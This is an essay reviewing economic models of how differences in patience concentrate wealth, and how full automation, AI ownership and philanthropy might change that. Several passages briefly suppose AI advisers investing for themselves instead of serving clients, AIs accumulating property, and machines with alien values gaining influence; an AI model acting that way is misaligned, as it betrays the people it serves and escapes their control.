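In model economies, patience that changes at random over time concentrates wealth more than equal patience does, but much less than permanent differences in patience do. In a standard model where everyone is equally patient and people save because their wages are uncertain, wealth is spread far too evenly, with a Gini index of 0.32 compared with 0.8 in the data. In 1998, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith showed, using numerical simulations, that the richest hold much more of the wealth when people's discount rates vary at random over time.

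If wages ended, patience would still vary randomly between generations, but this would no longer keep the distribution of wealth stable. In a wage economy, a family that has spent everything can start again when a patient heir saves from her earnings. Without wages, the ratio between two families' fortunes drifts up and down with each generation's luck, and nothing pulls it back. The two coin-tossing families in the last section were typically a factor of four apart after 330 years. After 3,300 years the factor would be about 86, and the gap would keep widening. Random changes in patience between generations would slow the concentration of wealth enormously but not limit it, and they would not slow a foundation whose trustees keep to its founder's aims.

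### When households die and new ones arrive

Economists describe very large fortunes with the Pareto exponent. If the exponent is α, doubling the threshold for being rich divides the number of rich people by 2 to the power α, so a lower exponent means more wealth at the very top. *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (Stachurski and Toda, 2019) gives an exponent of about 1.5 for wealth and 2 to 3 for income. Wealth is therefore more concentrated at the very top than income is.

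Their main theorem is that a broad class of models can't explain why wealth is more concentrated at the very top than income is. In these models, households live for ever, save only in a safe asset and have constant discount rates. The theorem holds even if some households are permanently more patient than others. When wages are uncertain, everyone saves partly as a precaution, and the extra saving pushes the asset's return below even the lowest discount rate. At that return, anyone who becomes rich enough spends more than the interest on her wealth, so large fortunes shrink.

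Births and deaths change the result. In a second model, Stachurski and Toda replace uncertain wages with a constant income for life. Each person faces a fixed chance of dying every year, and newborns replace the dead. The return now settles above the discount rate of at least one group, so patient people's wealth grows until they die, and a few live long enough to become very rich. The Pareto exponent depends on how often patient people die and how fast their wealth grows while they live. If 2 per cent die each year and the wealth of survivors grows by 1.35 per cent, the exponent is 1.5, close to the figure for real fortunes. No large fortunes appear if everyone is equally patient, so differences in patience are necessary as well as sufficient for large fortunes in this model.

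That match shows only that the mechanism could produce fortunes as large as real ones, because the growth rate in the example was chosen to fit. Births and deaths, changing patience and risky investments can all produce the same pattern, and Stachurski and Toda leave the choice among these explanations to empirical research.

Two features of the second model would be missing under full automation. First, the model counts the value of future income as wealth, so people are born with some. If that income were wages, people born after wages ended would start with nothing unless someone gave them capital or a right to payments. Second, death breaks up fortunes in the model because savings pass to a company that sells annuities, which pays its customers more while they live in return for keeping what they leave. If savings went instead to equally patient heirs or a permanent fund, death would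 not break up fortunes. Even without heirs, longer lives would weaken the mechanism. Halving the death rate would halve the exponent unless the return fell.

Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, keep Becker's immortal households but let the population grow through newcomers who have no wealth and whom existing households do not count as family. They prove that, when capital can replace labour easily enough and everyone's utility has the standard form, the economy has a single steady state, measured per person. In it, either the most patient households own all the capital, as Ramsey expected, or less patient households own some too.

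Newcomers can make this difference because they arrive with jobs but no machines. Capital per head stays constant only if existing owners keep saving, which they do only if the return stays above their discount rate. If enough people arrive, the return may also stay above the discount rate of the less patient, who then save too. In the example with discount rates of 2 and 4 per cent, a capital share of one third, a tenth of people patient and a θ of 1, a rough calculation suggests that the patient still own everything unless the population grows by more than 2.4 per cent a year.

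Full automation would end this effect, because newcomers without wealth or wages would have nothing to save. Newcomers would also no longer make capital scarce, since production wouldn't need their labor. Ownership would then shift only among the people who already had capital when wages ended and anyone they gave or left it to. The effect would return if newcomers received a regular income from another source.

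### Other reasons to hold capital

In Becker's economy, people save only in order to spend later. Suen adds a taste for wealth itself. A household then keeps its wealth steady when

ρ = r + v,

where v is the yearly benefit it gets simply from owning another dollar, measured in dollars of spending. Since v shrinks as wealth grows relative to spending, each household can find an amount of wealth that balances the equation. A patient household needs only a small v, so it holds a lot. An impatient household needs a larger v and holds less, but it no longer runs its savings down to zero.

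Suppose that in the same example, without population growth, a 1 per cent rise in wealth pleases every household half as much as a 1 per cent rise in spending. With a θ of 1, the return falls to about 1.2 per cent, below both groups' discount rates, and the patient tenth own about 52 per cent of the capital instead of all of it. In a version matched to American data, Suen also finds that a stronger taste for wealth makes its distribution more equal.

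In a linear economy, the same taste for wealth would have much less effect. The return there never falls, so it can't drop below anyone's discount rate. Each household would save as though its discount rate were a third lower, which turns rates of 2 and 4 per cent into 1.3 and 2.7. Because the gap is smaller, the patient would take 50 per cent longer to build the same lead, but they would still end up with nearly everything. If the taste varied between households, an impatient household might end up with nearly everything instead. A household that discounted at 4 per cent but cared three times as much about wealth as about spending would save as though its rate were 1 per cent. Its wealth would grow faster than that of a household that discounted at 2 per cent and saved only to spend.

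Suen lists other exceptions to Becker's result, including one that Sorger found in 2002. It arises when households are large enough to notice that their saving affects the return on capital. A patient owner who knows that more capital will lower her return has a reason to stop saving sooner. The return then stays above her discount rate, so others can own capital too. This exception also depends on the return falling as capital grows. In a linear economy, even the largest owner could keep investing without lowering her return.

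Patience can also raise wages. Suen's simplest model produces a large group of people with little wealth and a very small group with a great deal, as in the United States, but people's earnings hardly differ. When he also lets people invest in education, patient people study longer, earn more and own more, and the model comes close to American inequality in both wealth and income. This would also explain why studies link patience to schooling. Suen doesn't claim that patience explains American inequality by itself, and his model leaves out many other influences, including unstable earnings and redistributive taxes.

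If patience works partly through schooling, it already gives some advantage to patient people who start with no capital, because they can invest by studying as long as somebody pays the fees. Full automation would make skills nearly worthless in the labour market, so a patient person born without capital would have no way to turn patience into income.

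## What changes when machines can do all the work?

As long as production needs workers, a share of a country's income goes to wages, no matter how patient the owners of capital are. Whether that share grows or shrinks as machines accumulate depends on how easily machines can replace workers.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5 per cent more, it is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, capital and labour are *gross complements*, and adding capital lowers the share of income that goes to its owners. When it is above 1, they are *gross substitutes*, and adding capital raises that share.

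### What more machines do to wages and returns

A hypothetical country has capital worth $1,000 billion and produces $300 billion a year. Workers receive $200 billion and owners $100 billion, so each dollar of capital earns 10 cents a year before subtracting wear and tear. Owners then build more machines, while the workforce and the technology stay the same. The table shows the results under the standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution between capital and labor.

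| Elasticity | Capital ($bn) | Yield before wear and tear | Owners' income ($bn) | Wages ($bn) | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 0.5 (complements) | 2,000 | 3.6% | 72 | 288 | 20% |
| 0.5 (complements) | 100,000 | 0.002% | 2 | 446 | 0.5% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 2,000 | 8% | 161 | 228 | 41% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 100,000 | 4% | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |
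| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the capital stock cuts the owners' joint income by 28 per cent and raises wages by 44 per cent. Each owner gains by building another machine, but the other owners lose more than she gains. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert in which a few people own all the oases. Each can earn more by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone who drinks it benefits. In practice, owners would stop long before they had a hundred times as many machines, because the machines would no longer earn enough to cover their upkeep.

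With an elasticity of 2, the owners' income keeps growing and their share approaches 100 per cent. Wages also quadruple in the table, even as the workers' share of income falls from 67 to 17 per cent. Trammell draws the same distinction between wages and the workers' share in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*. He argues that, on the most straightforward model, wages rise once machines can do everything people can. Human bodies work as well as before, and people can still gain by specialising and trading unless robots are better at every task by the same proportion. He also thinks wages could fall to zero, partly because people might slow down production lines designed for machines. A worker who did one step in ten could slow production or lower the quality of the whole product, so firms might not want her even at a very low wage.

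Piketty argued that capital and labour have been substitutes for centuries. He pointed out that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, capital's share of income should have risen in that period, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the capital stock and the capital share did move in opposite directions once he left out housing and accounted properly for wear and tear and the changing price of capital goods.

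Most other evidence also counts against Piketty. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that, at least in the United States, firms cannot easily replace labour with capital. The richest economies have also grown at a fairly steady pace. If capital could already produce goods without labour, each improvement in technology would have made capital accumulate faster and permanently raised the growth rate.

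All this evidence comes from economies where machines need people somewhere along the supply chain. If full automation removed that need, the yield would stop falling, as in the bottom rows of the table, and the country would become the linear economy described in the second section.

### Christiano's simple model

Christiano's model has no workers. This year's resources produce next year's, and whoever controls them now also controls what they produce. If all owners reinvested everything, the world would grow but nobody's share would change. But some owners have values that favour spending now. If two owners start with equal resources, and one spends 1 per cent of theirs every year while the other spends nothing, the first will have half as much as the second after about 70 years. Extremely patient owners eventually hold nearly everything, and the distribution then stays fixed unless some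 of them lose patience. Anyone who received 1 per cent of the world's resources at that point and reinvested all of it could keep 1 per cent for a very long time.

Christiano acknowledged that the model does not fit the facts. Saving rates near 100 per cent do not dominate the world economy, and he saw little sign that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has predictably affected the present. He argued that this is because the most important resources are people, and however much of the world someone controls today, they can't control the people who will be alive in the next generation. He attributed this to human biology, a product of evolution that people barely understand or influence.

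Machines, land and ideas are different because the people who produce or acquire them can usually own and direct them. If machine intelligence pushed wages below what people need to live on, people would still make decisions, but their labour would hardly count as a resource. Christiano's model might then fit, though he was far from certain of this. He also worried that the transition itself might give much of the world's influence to machines with values unlike ours.

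His explanation overlaps with Becker's theorem, in which the most patient household owns all the capital but still can't buy anyone else's wages. It also covers succession. A patient owner needs patient successors, and full automation would not supply them. Her heirs would have their own preferences and could spend what she had saved, unless she found a way to prevent it.

### The argument of *Capital in the 22nd Century*

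Trammell and Patel note that the Gini index in the United States is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If every American owned the same mix of assets, the Gini index for income would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100 per cent.

They expect inequality to rise further, because poorer people tend to own assets that are less likely to gain from automation. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Its price doesn't reflect much valuable land either, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Company shares are more likely to gain. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. Ownership of private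 start-ups is even more concentrated.

Inequality grows if the rich save more or earn higher returns. The rich have saved more in the past, for whatever reason. Trammell and Patel argue that they can also earn higher returns because investing has fixed costs. A large fund can hire better managers, investigate companies that publish little about themselves, and buy into them before they go public. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned outsized returns from 1980 to 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size.

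Trammell and Patel see a trend towards private ownership that could widen this gap. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Much of a modern firm's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess and that loses value if the firm explains it to them. Extreme inequality would strengthen the trend, because a firm has little reason to bear the costs of going public when ordinary investors own almost nothing. But AI might make such firms easier to value, or make it cheaper to pool small savings. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, recorded in 2026, Trammell guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier for ordinary people despite the recent rise in private ownership.

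A gap in returns can cancel a gap in patience. In the growth formula g = (r − ρ)/θ, two extra points of return raise an owner's growth rate as much as a discount rate two points lower. Suppose large investors earn a tenth more than small ones. The gap is half a point when small investors earn 5 per cent, and three points when they earn 30 per cent. In the second case, with θ = 1, a large investor who discounts at 3 per cent would grow her wealth by 30 per cent a year, while a small one who discounts at 1 per cent would grow his by 29. In the second section, a million patient small holders gradually overtook nine impatient founders, but with this gap in returns they would never catch up.

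Automation would also end two ways for poor countries to catch up that depend on wages. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, cited by Trammell and Patel, argue that this catching up stops when capital can replace labour. A country with a tenth of another's capital per person would then keep roughly a tenth of its income per person, unless it saved more or earned higher returns. If its people's discount rate were two percentage points lower, with θ = 1, it would need about 115 years to draw level. Natural resources would help little, since they bring in only around 5 per cent of the world's income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

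Young people in every country also catch up with their elders by saving out of their wages. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel think this prospect would lead the rich to invest in ways to bind their heirs, such as trusts that support descendants but keep them from spending the fund quickly. AI agents may also be better than people at sticking to a commitment. Foundations could grow richer too, even though American law requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. A foundation earning 30 per cent could comply and still grow by 25 per cent.

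From all this, Trammell and Patel derive the advantages listed in the first section: initial wealth, high saving, well-judged risk and binding commitments. They contrast this list with the view that the future belongs to whoever has the most children. They don't estimate how much each advantage matters. The example with returns shows that any one of the others could outweigh patience.

### Human services and cheap robots

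The argument depends on the capital share approaching 100 per cent, but Imas doubts that this is inevitable. He predicts in *What will be scarce?* that cheap automation will push spending towards a *relational sector* of goods and services that people value partly because a particular human provided them. Automation has moved workers between sectors before, as when 40 per cent of the American workforce left farming.

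The sector could include far more than ballet and handmade pots. A doctor spends much of her time on insurance forms and phone calls, which AI could take over. If patients would pay extra to hear the diagnosis from her, she would keep a job and perhaps a high income. Imas and his colleagues tested the idea by asking people to pay real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, people paid much more if a human had made it than if an AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while the price of the AI print didn't change. People in this experiment paid for a link to the artist, and paid less when many others could have it. That preference may not support billions of jobs, and Imas says economists lack the data to tell how widespread it is.

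Suppose machine-made goods become 100 times as plentiful while the supply of human services stays fixed. If the price of the goods falls by 99 per cent relative to the price of the services, the ratio of spending on the two stays the same. If it falls by more, a larger share of income goes to people. Computing has fit the second case for decades. The world has trillions of times as many transistors as it once had, yet Patel cites research by the economist Chad Jones showing that the share of the economy spent on computing has declined. The trend may be changing, since Nvidia's H100 AI chip, according to Patel, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had three years earlier.

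Trammell replies that machines bring new goods as well as making existing ones cheaper. He imagines a Mongolian economist in 1400 who expects people to get all the horses, yogurt and yurts they want and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he says it could go either way. Imas considers this a different question from his own, which is how spending and jobs will shift as AI makes today's commodities cheap. A commenter on his essay objects that the labour share also depends on new machine-made goods. The objection is right, but nobody has data on demand for goods that don't exist yet, so the disagreement is about a forecast.

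If Imas is right, the wage economy described in the last section would continue, and patient people could own all the capital without receiving most of the income. But as they came to own more, their tastes would have more influence on what the economy produced. Trammell argues that people who never tire of what machines can provide will save the most and end up with most of the wealth. Nearly all of their spending would go to capital, and so would nearly all of the world's income.

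Imas's other objection is that if people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, more machines would earn little, so the rich would have less reason to invest and more reason to spend. Patel found low returns hard to reconcile with explosive growth, but Trammell pointed out that the two can coexist. Suppose one robot becomes 100 in a year by building copies. The owner's return is 9,900 per cent measured in robots. But if the price of a robot falls by 99 per cent relative to a ballet ticket over the same year, she can buy no more tickets than before, so her return measured in tickets is zero.

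A low return would make everyone's wealth grow more slowly, but the impatient would still fall behind, because the return doesn't affect relative wealth when everyone's utility has the same curvature. Imas's objection is a stronger challenge to the assumption of equal curvature. Owners who soon have enough will behave differently from owners who always want more, even if both discount the future at the same rate.

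### How far the capital share could rise

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but says it could stop at 60 or 70 per cent rather than reach 100. He argues that it can reach 100 only if capital replaces labour perfectly or grows without limit relative to labour. Perfect replacement may not be enough by itself. In the bottom rows of the table, workers still earn $200 billion, and their share approaches zero only because owners keep adding machines.

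Owners keep adding machines only while the yield covers wear and tear and leaves enough to make waiting worthwhile. When the elasticity is 2, the yield in the table falls towards 3.3 per cent but never below it. Suppose machines lose 5 per cent of their value each year and the most patient household discounts at 2 per cent. In an economy that ends up without growth, saving stops when the yield has fallen to 7 per cent. The country then has 3.3 times its original capital, and the capital share is 48 per cent. With the same elasticity, if machines lost only 1 per cent of their value each year, the yield would never fall far enough to stop accumulation, and the capital share would approach 100 per cent.

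Albrecht thinks fast progress makes the requirement harder to meet. A chip loses value when a better one comes out, even if it still works perfectly. If AI equipment loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers require 3 per cent for waiting, each new machine must yield more than 33 per cent, however many machines already exist. He calls this a high bar, and any lasting shortage of land or energy would raise it. He acknowledges that the same progress also makes machines cheaper to build. A machine that costs $100 and brings in $25 a year yields only 25 per cent, but if next year's equivalent costs $50 and still brings in $25, it yields 50 per cent. Trammell and Patel would expect yields to stay well above the bar. Neither side can show which effect will be larger.

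Albrecht assumes that all savers have the same rate of impatience. If their rates differ, only the lowest matters, as in Becker's economy. In Albrecht's example, a group that didn't discount the future at all would lower the threshold for the yield from 33 to 30 per cent. If the yield later fell below 30 per cent, the economy would settle at Becker's steady state.

### Whether humans would own the capital

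In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, and calls it basic math. He is impatient with Albrecht's reply because he sees little point in asking how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it already has. That is a fair objection to applying Albrecht's model to such a world, but Albrecht mainly asks whether an economy would ever reach that point.

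Zvi himself objects to premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Their argument holds only if humans survive, remain the main owners of capital, and can make sensible investment decisions when AI systems far outmatch them. Courts or governments must also keep respecting private property for as long as the compounding lasts, even when the property is a galaxy. He considers these premises implausible in a world with AI that powerful. If AIs could own property, he expects the best investors among them to end up with all the capital. If they couldn't, he thinks that they would struggle to trade and that the property system itself might stop working.

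A comment under Trammell and Patel's essay suggests that AIs might outperform human owners because rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and whoever understands them first can buy them before ordinary investors know what to buy. Trammell and Patel assume instead that people with equal budgets could get equally good AI advice. Their assumption is reasonable if the advisers serve their clients faithfully, but it would fail if the advisers began to invest for themselves.

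If AIs could own property, the growth formula would apply to them too. An AI with a low discount rate would gain wealth as a patient family does, without having to worry about its heirs. So Zvi's objection casts doubt on the claim that today's rich will inherit the future, but not on the claim that patient owners gain wealth faster than impatient ones wherever property is secure.

### Sudden changes in ownership

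These arguments about compounding all concern a slow process. Ownership might also change abruptly when the technology arrives, and the slow and abrupt changes can work in opposite directions.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a small yearly chance that AI suddenly raises total consumption by 50 per cent and halves the share that goes to a typical household. The household's consumption then falls by a quarter, while the owners of private AI companies take the rest of the total. The household can't buy shares in those companies, so it buys publicly traded AI stocks as partial insurance. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent and there is no risk of extinction, investors pay 26.5 times the yearly dividend for AI stocks and 13.3 times for other stocks.

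AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen says in a preface that one of its propositions, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as stated. The stock prices do not depend on that proposition. Chen assumed the halving, so the model can't show that a jump of that size is likely. Suppose the household starts with 70 per cent of consumption, a figure Chen uses in some examples, and one jump cuts this to 35 per cent. Gaining the same share through patience alone, with a discount rate two points lower and θ = 1, would take the AI owners about 73 years.

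Chen's model contains no differences in patience. It has one representative household, and it doesn't describe how the AI owners choose between saving and spending. After a jump, the new owners might be the most patient people in the economy or the least.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L's essay on AGI and inequality, considers what might undo a jump in inequality even if everyone earned the same rate of return afterwards. Large families could split up the new fortunes. If a founder has four children and each of them has four, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth. But very high returns could offset this, and some of the rich would have few children.

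The post also gives an example in which everyone receives $50,000 a year and money grows a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who saves half of that income has $25 million a year later, while friends who spent theirs have only the next payment. A billionaire who invested everything has $1 trillion, which is still 40,000 times as much as the saver has, the same ratio as when they both invested. High returns favor people who save something over those who save nothing, but they don't close the relative gap between two people who both reinvest everything.

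People who expect a jump may change how much they save before it comes. In Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete for AI labour, and each wants to be richer than the others when AI arrives. If AI labour goes to households in proportion to their wealth, they begin by saving around 80 per cent of output. One-year interest rates start at about 10 per cent if households believe the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's predictions, and at about 16 per cent if they believe those on the forecasting site Metaculus, both as they stood when Maresca built the model.

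Without the contest for AI labour, the interest rate starts at about 3 per cent. Households then save less, and even run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect AI to make them richer later. The contest raises interest rates because anyone who lends money gives up a chance to hold capital when AI arrives. Saving makes capital more plentiful and lowers what it earns in production, but households still want it for the AI labour it will bring them.

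Maresca gives all households the same wealth and a discount rate of about 1 per cent, so they save at the same rate and end up with equal shares. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less. He calls the predicted saving rates extreme and expects real households to respond less. Even so, the model shows that saving rates can rise enormously without any change in patience.

If households in the race did differ in patience, a small lead could become a large one. In the linear economy with θ = 1, a two-point gap in discount rates would leave the more patient of two initially equally rich households 22 per cent richer after ten years. If AI arrived then and AI labour went to households in proportion to wealth, the richer one would get 22 per cent more of it. If AI labour went in proportion to the square of wealth, one of the cases Maresca considers, the richer one would get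 49 per cent more. But under that squared rule, a household that began the decade twice as rich as an equally patient neighbour, and stayed twice as rich, would get four times as much as the neighbour.

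## Who would the most patient actors be?

To keep gaining a larger share of wealth for centuries, an owner needs a reason to save, goals that more wealth would still advance, and successors who stick to the plan. Few people have all three, and most people's plans end when they die. Human impatience also has biological causes that may not apply to a foundation or a machine, so the most patient owners of the future may not resemble today's biggest savers.

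### Where human impatience comes from

Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), estimates the discount rate that natural selection would favour. Suppose a mother can use some food now or save it for her daughter to use at the same age. The daughter will then have the same prospects of further children as the mother has now, but only a one in two chance of carrying any given gene of the mother's. Saving therefore spreads the mother's genes only if the benefit at least doubles by then. With 28.9 years between generations and a population that doesn't grow, this requires a return of ln 2/28.9, or about 2.4 per cent a year. Rogers rounds this to 2 per cent and predicts that long-term interest rates should settle near it.

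His model also predicts that young adults are the least patient. A woman of 20 discounts the next five years at 5.9 per cent a year, but the years between 35 and 40 at only 0.7 per cent. For delays of more than 50 years, people of every age discount at about 2 per cent.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accept the biological approach but show that the 2 per cent doesn't follow. A mother of 20 can save for when her newborn is 20, and a mother of 30 can save for when hers is 30. Savings need to grow 3.5 per cent a year to double in 20 years but only 2.3 per cent to double in 30, so no single interest rate can balance both decisions. Rogers also values children as if they all started out alike, which can't be true if some inherit more than others. In Robson and Szentes's example, the required return depends on the chances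 of survival at each age and can't be reduced to a simple figure.

Even if Rogers were right, his figure would be too low to explain how people behave in tests. Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* contrasts evolutionary estimates of a couple of per cent with measured rates of 10 per cent or more. The risk of death doesn't explain the difference, since according to *Why wait?* (2026) it predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in humans and animals. Collins describes a partial explanation by the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, based on risks that affect everybody at once. If one coin toss per generation either doubles a whole population or wipes it out, the average outcome is a constant population, but the likely outcome is extinction. Separate tosses for each family would be far less dangerous to the population.

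Nations, religions and firms also compete to shape the future, as genes do. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks why none of them has become dominant by saving. Investment returns have long been well above the economy's growth rate, so a patient religion could have bought future influence cheaply.

Hanson considers three explanations. Genes may still control culture and impose their own discount rate, which he takes from Rogers. (A reader objects that ageing explains most discounting, since people have little reason to save for a self who will be old.) People may be so bad at long-term planning that their groups learned not to trust them with big plans or with wealth they could steal. Or cultures may learn slowly, and so far have found ways to invest in the distant future in only a few areas, such as converting outsiders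 and teaching the young. Hanson leans towards slow learning. In *Long Views Are Coming*, on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that competition will eventually produce groups that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these groups will then dominate.

The evidence doesn't show which of Hanson's explanations is right, and they have different implications for AI. If people fail to save because they plan poorly, good AI advisers could solve the problem for any family or church that wanted to save. If the cause is genetic impatience, better advice would only help impatient people get what they want sooner, and long-term planners would have to be organisations or machines that people don't closely control. Hanson admits that he is hesitant about creating such organisations.

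### Longer lives and faster minds

Longer lives would widen the wealth gap between people who are already patient and everyone else, while leaving most impatient people impatient. Suppose two owners have a θ of 1, face a 2 per cent yearly risk of death and don't care about heirs. One has a discount rate of 1 per cent, so she spends 3 per cent of her wealth each year. The other has a rate of 10 per cent and spends 12 per cent. If medicine removed the risk of death, the first would cut her spending by two thirds and the second by a sixth. Hanson doubts that longer lives would make people think much further ahead, because even immortals can put the short run first.

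Later parenthood might also make people more patient, but more slowly. By Rogers's formula, if people had children at 100 instead of 29, selection would favour a discount rate of 0.7 per cent. But that would take many generations of very long-lived people, and Robson and Szentes reject this part of Rogers's paper.

Another problem is that minds running on computers could experience time at a different speed. Suppose a mind runs ten times as fast as a human brain and discounts benefits by 1 per cent for each year it experiences, which is about 10 per cent per calendar year. With a return of 30 per cent and a θ of 1, its wealth would grow by 20 per cent a year, compared with 29 per cent for a human with the same discount rate per experienced year. At 30 times human speed, its wealth wouldn't grow.

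A mind that ran slower than a human's would be more patient in calendar time. At a tenth of human speed, a discount rate of 1 per cent per experienced year becomes 0.1 per cent per calendar year. Hanson, writing about a future economy of ems (computer emulations of human brains), suggests putting slow ems in charge of long-term decisions because they would naturally take longer views.

The conversion applies only to minds that discount by experienced time. A fast mind that wants something to exist in the year 3000 has no reason to care less about it just because the wait feels long. It could also pause itself, or leave its money with a slower copy.

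### Families, foundations and states

Institutions can outlive their members, but to stay patient they need a lasting purpose and people who will keep to it. A family trust meant to keep descendants comfortable has little use for more money once they are comfortable, while one meant to keep the family ahead of other families can always use more. Similarly, a foundation set up to cure one disease may finish its work, but one that aims to reduce suffering in general probably won't.

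States that fear other states have an open-ended reason to save, because their security depends on how strong their rivals are. States differ in patience, though. Trammell points out that most governments in rich countries publish the discount rates they use to judge public projects, and that these rates vary. States could also save for reasons other than rivalry. In the June 2026 conversation with Imas and Patel, Trammell said that poor countries should start buying into the world economy now, either through sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) or by helping citizens buy shares.

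All these institutions have trouble binding their successors. Heirs can go to court to break a trust, trustees can reinterpret a charter, and a parliament can repeal the law that protects a wealth fund. Suppose a founder who doesn't discount expects an even chance, every 30 years, that someone will capture her fund and spend it on something she doesn't care about. If her θ is 1, she has as much reason to spend early as a founder who discounts at 2.3 per cent a year and faces no risk of capture. That is close to the rate Rogers derived for a mother and her daughter, and the reason is similar, since each generation has a one in two chance of carrying on what the last one wanted.

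Christiano thought that foundations drift because they have to hire staff, who influence what the foundation does and slowly move its values back towards those of the people available to work for it. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the AI researcher Tom Davidson discuss the same danger for donors who save for a long time. They consider, as one remedy, handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. This protects the plan if the donor later changes their mind, but the foundation still needs people to apply the constitution.

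AI trustees could keep a foundation to its founder's goals better than human trustees. If they reliably followed a charter and could be copied exactly, the foundation would no longer need to find like-minded staff in each generation. But the founder would have to trust whoever built and updated the trustees. And if no one could reinterpret the charter, the foundation might keep funding a goal long after it had stopped making sense.

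### Do altruists inherit the future?

Some people think that future people matter as much as those alive now. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, starts from the premise that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. Anyone who fully accepted this would have a discount rate of zero. They would also be slow to satiate, since a larger fortune could help more people.

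In "Why might the future be good?", Christiano argued that the future will be much more altruistic than the present, whereas many people expect competition to leave only ruthless self-interest. He thought evolution favours patience rather than selfishness as such, and that most selfish wants concern the near term. On his account, anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, has an incentive to survive, gather resources and resist attack. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people will therefore compete for resources in much the same way as someone who wants it full of copies of himself. People who mainly want pleasant lives for themselves will spend their resources and lose influence.

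He also explained why this hasn't happened yet. Animals, including humans, rarely choose what to do by working backwards from a distant goal. People also can't control what the next generation will value, as he noted in his other essay. Machine intelligence could change both, because it might plan over long periods and let its makers choose the next generation's values directly.

Showing that impatient actors lose doesn't show that altruists win, because other actors can be just as patient. Christiano's example includes a patient egoist who wants copies of himself everywhere, and who would gain share just as fast as the altruist. So would a dynasty devoted to its name, or a movement that wants everyone to follow its religion. Suppose altruists start with 1 per cent of all wealth, other patient owners with 9 per cent, and impatient people with 90 per cent. Compounding eventually shrinks the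 impatient people's share to almost nothing, but altruists then own only about 10 per cent. Selection for patience can't raise that figure, because it favours all patient owners equally, whatever their goals.

Christiano replied partly that 10 per cent may be enough. He suspected that altruists would create most of the value in the world, by their own standards, even if they controlled only 1 per cent of resources. He also expected people's long-term preferences to resemble the moral views they state today, and to leave room for bargaining. But he based that expectation mostly on academics and intellectuals, and warned that they may not be typical. Long lifespans would weaken the argument further, because someone who could live for thousands of years could care only about himself and still have excellent reasons to save.

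Altruists may also choose to spend early. In the survey of effective altruists that Trammell cites, 10 per cent of respondents reported a discount rate of 5 per cent a year or more. Even those with a rate of zero may see reasons to hurry, as a recent dispute among them shows. MacAskill argues that large donors who take AI seriously could grow their money 10- to 100-fold by investing it, and should keep most of it for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He adds that by then they could hire AI workers instead of struggling to find staff. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

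According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill would have a large donor give away perhaps 5 per cent of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, thinks 30 to 50 per cent would be better. Much philanthropic money is tied up in shares of AI companies and will arrive later. In Manifund's example, a donor with $1 billion could supply half of this year's funding. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, everyone else's will have grown tenfold too, and her $10 billion will be about 1 per cent of the $1 trillion given that year. Manifund adds that organisations take time to build, and that donors should act while humans still have some influence.

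In Trammell's model of two funders, the patient one waits because the other spends early. Manifund argues for spending early because it expects other donors to spend late. Both conclusions depend on when others spend, not only on the donor's discount rate. A donor who cares equally about all times should spend when money is scarcest relative to the good it can do.

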